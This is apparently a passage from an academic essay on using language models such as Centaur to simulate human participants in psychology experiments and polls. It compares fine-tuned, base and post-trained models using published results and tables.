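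The best-known attempt is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of written transcripts from 160 psychology experiments with about 60,000 participants and over 10 million choices. The training loss included only the tokens that recorded a participant's choice. They kept Llama's own parameters fixed and trained additional ones equal to 0.15% of the original number.

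They then compared Centaur with Llama and with models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. The table gives the average surprisal (in natural logarithms) of people's choices, so lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A choice among three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
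| Logical reasoning, a new domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A surprisal of 0.44 corresponds to a probability of about 64% for the participant's choice, compared with 56% for Llama's 0.58. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one experiment.

This measure is cross-entropy calculated only on the words that record choices, so for a transcript of human decisions, fit to text and fit to human data are the same. Like cross-entropy on ordinary text, the measure doesn't show what the model would do by itself.

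### Predicting a choice and making one

Suppose a volunteer chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. The left one pays out more often for 50 rounds, then the right one does. The volunteer picks left 55 times, then notices the change and picks right 45 times. After the first round, a program that always predicts "same as last time" predicts 98 of the remaining 99 choices correctly. But if the program plays by itself, starting on the left, it never switches.

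Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, use a similar example to distinguish predicting behavior from generating it. On a task like this one, Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did, though the choices came from a standard learning model, not from people. But when Centaur had to play alone, it adapted less clearly to the change, and in some runs it never switched. On the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where people must work out a hidden sorting rule that changes without warning, Centaur made many more errors than people.

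Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play alone, with better results. In a slot-machine task that tests how much people explore when they have more choices left, it averaged 54.1 points, against 52.8 for people, and explored about as much. Namazova and colleagues used the same task and found that Centaur did not respond to the number of remaining choices as people do. Binz's team had looked at total reward and a fitted measure of exploration, while Namazova's looked at how often Centaur picked the better machine at each point. Simulated participants can evidently match people on one statistic but not on another, so a psychologist has to check the one her experiment depends on.

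Centaur's predictions may also depend too much on earlier choices. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, report that Centaur beat specialized models even with no task in the prompt, but did worse than those models on other tasks when the history of choices was removed. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) replaced the instructions in four experiments with an order to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialized models in all four, though less well than with the real instructions. The paper presents this as evidence that Centaur doesn't understand instructions.

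That conclusion seems too strong. The prompt still contained the participants' earlier choices, which were not all "J" and so were evidence that these people weren't following the instruction. A good predictor of real people should use that evidence. But a simulated participant in a new experiment has no human history to follow, so for that use the model's dependence on earlier choices is a serious problem.

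New materials are difficult for other models too. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words in each of 30 moral scenarios from an earlier study, where GPT-3.5's ratings had correlated with people's at 0.95. People rated cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" at −2.94 and "to shave him" at +0.48, while GPT-4o-mini gave −3.90 and −3.82. People rated closing an elevator door before an elderly neighbor could get in at −2.36, but at +1.22 when the neighbor was changed to a mosquito. The model's rating only moved from −3.47 to −3.28.

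They report notable discrepancies for Centaur as well and recommend checking a model against people for every new application. This removes much of the benefit of using a model, since a psychologist who has already tested people may not need one. A model could still help her choose among 50 versions of an experiment, if she then runs the best few with volunteers.

Bowers and colleagues object in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Centaur lacks basic human limits and that predicting behavior doesn't explain it. The objection about explanation counts against Centaur as a theory of the mind but not as a stand-in for human volunteers. The lack of human limits is a problem for both uses, because a simulated volunteer with perfect recall would be useless for trying out a memory experiment.

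### Base models and assistants as simulated people

Most researchers who simulate participants use post-trained models, which are easier to get and to instruct. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared these models with their base versions on Psych-201, a collection of 26 million responses from about 208,000 participants. The base models predicted people's responses better than the post-trained models did in almost every comparison. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for models tuned to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models.

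Those effects are small but growing. In the Qwen family, the gap from instruction tuning rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept improving. Telling a model the participant's age, nationality and other details changed its predictions of individuals by at most 0.02. Post-training doesn't have to make models less human-like, since Centaur also had further training and beat the model it was built from by 0.28 on tasks it hadn't trained on. The effect depends on whether the further training rewards correct and helpful answers or the answers people give.

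Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found that whether a base or a post-trained model better predicts human decisions depends on the task. They compared 120 pairs of these models on over 10,000 decisions people made in games with several rounds, such as bargaining. The base model predicted people better in 213 comparisons and the post-trained model in 22, though many of the pairs come from the same few model families, so these are far from 235 independent results. The post-trained model more often predicted better on games played only once (57 comparisons to 14) and on choices between lotteries (62 to 28).

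The bargaining results show the same reversal within a single game. Post-trained models won 61 to 32 in the first round, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on. Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training moves predictions toward behavior that people approve of or textbooks recommend. This makes predictions better when people act that way, as they often do in a single simple decision, and worse once they start to retaliate or bluff.

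The models divide differently again on opinion polls. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of using a model to predict a population's answers. Emulating the population means generating many individual answers and counting them, while estimating it means asking the model directly what percentage of people would give each answer. The paper uses 59 questions from an American survey on economic issues. The error in the table is the average distance answers would have to move along the four-option scale to match the survey. Guessing 25% for every option would give an error of 0.582.

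| Model | Emulating: base | Emulating: post-trained | Estimating: base | Estimating: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

Base models were clearly better at emulating people, while post-trained models were usually better at estimating percentages. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best estimates, with an error of 0.267. Post-trained models produced simulated interviews that were much more alike, and they made groups such as Democrats and Republicans differ about twice as much as they really do. Base models made these differences about 30% too small. Someone who needs only the percentages should probably ask a post-trained model, but someone who needs a varied set of simulated people should start with a base model.

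How much people disagree matters too. *SimBench* (2025) found that base models were generally more accurate on questions that divided people, while instruction-tuned models were more accurate on those where people agreed.

### Does purpose settle everything?

"Simulating people" is too broad a purpose to guide the choice of model. Different models can be best for simulating the tenth round of a bargaining game, a single lottery choice and an opinion poll. New uses can also need their own standards. Pachocki's proposal, for example, uses loss as an early warning of dangerous abilities.

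Fit to text is useful for interpreting other evaluations, but they can make sense without it. With base models, a high loss often explains failures elsewhere. But researchers usually need only a less demanding check. Shapira and colleagues excluded a pair of models from a game if either gave less than 80% of its probability to the permitted answers, because a model that doesn't treat "accept" and "reject" as the options reveals little about bargaining. A post-trained assistant can pass that check even if it has a poor loss on ordinary text.

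A model's purpose also doesn't determine whether a claim about it is true. Camoscio may summarize the news well enough for its users, but that doesn't make it a good model of Italian. Anyone who claims that it is one has to test it against Italian text.

The hardest cases involve one model with several jobs. Binz and colleagues suggest that simulated patients could help train psychiatrists. A chatbot used for this might have to play a confused patient and then, as a tutor, explain the correct diagnosis. It would be better to set a minimum score for each job and compare only the models that meet both than to average the two scores, because a very high score as a tutor could hide a very low score as a patient.

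Another solution is to use two versions of one model. Centaur adds so few parameters to Llama that the same copy of Llama could run with them for simulation and without them for other work. Nissim thinks a single approach can't serve both authenticity and intervention, but Centaur is some evidence that the conflict isn't always severe. Its scores on ordinary machine-learning benchmarks held steady or improved after tuning. Those benchmarks mostly measure whether answers are correct, though, so they don't show that Centaur would make a good assistant.

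Researchers often can't choose the version they want, because the leading companies don't release their base models. Those with access only to an assistant can reasonably use it to estimate how a population would answer a poll, but they should be much more careful about treating its individual answers as those of different people.
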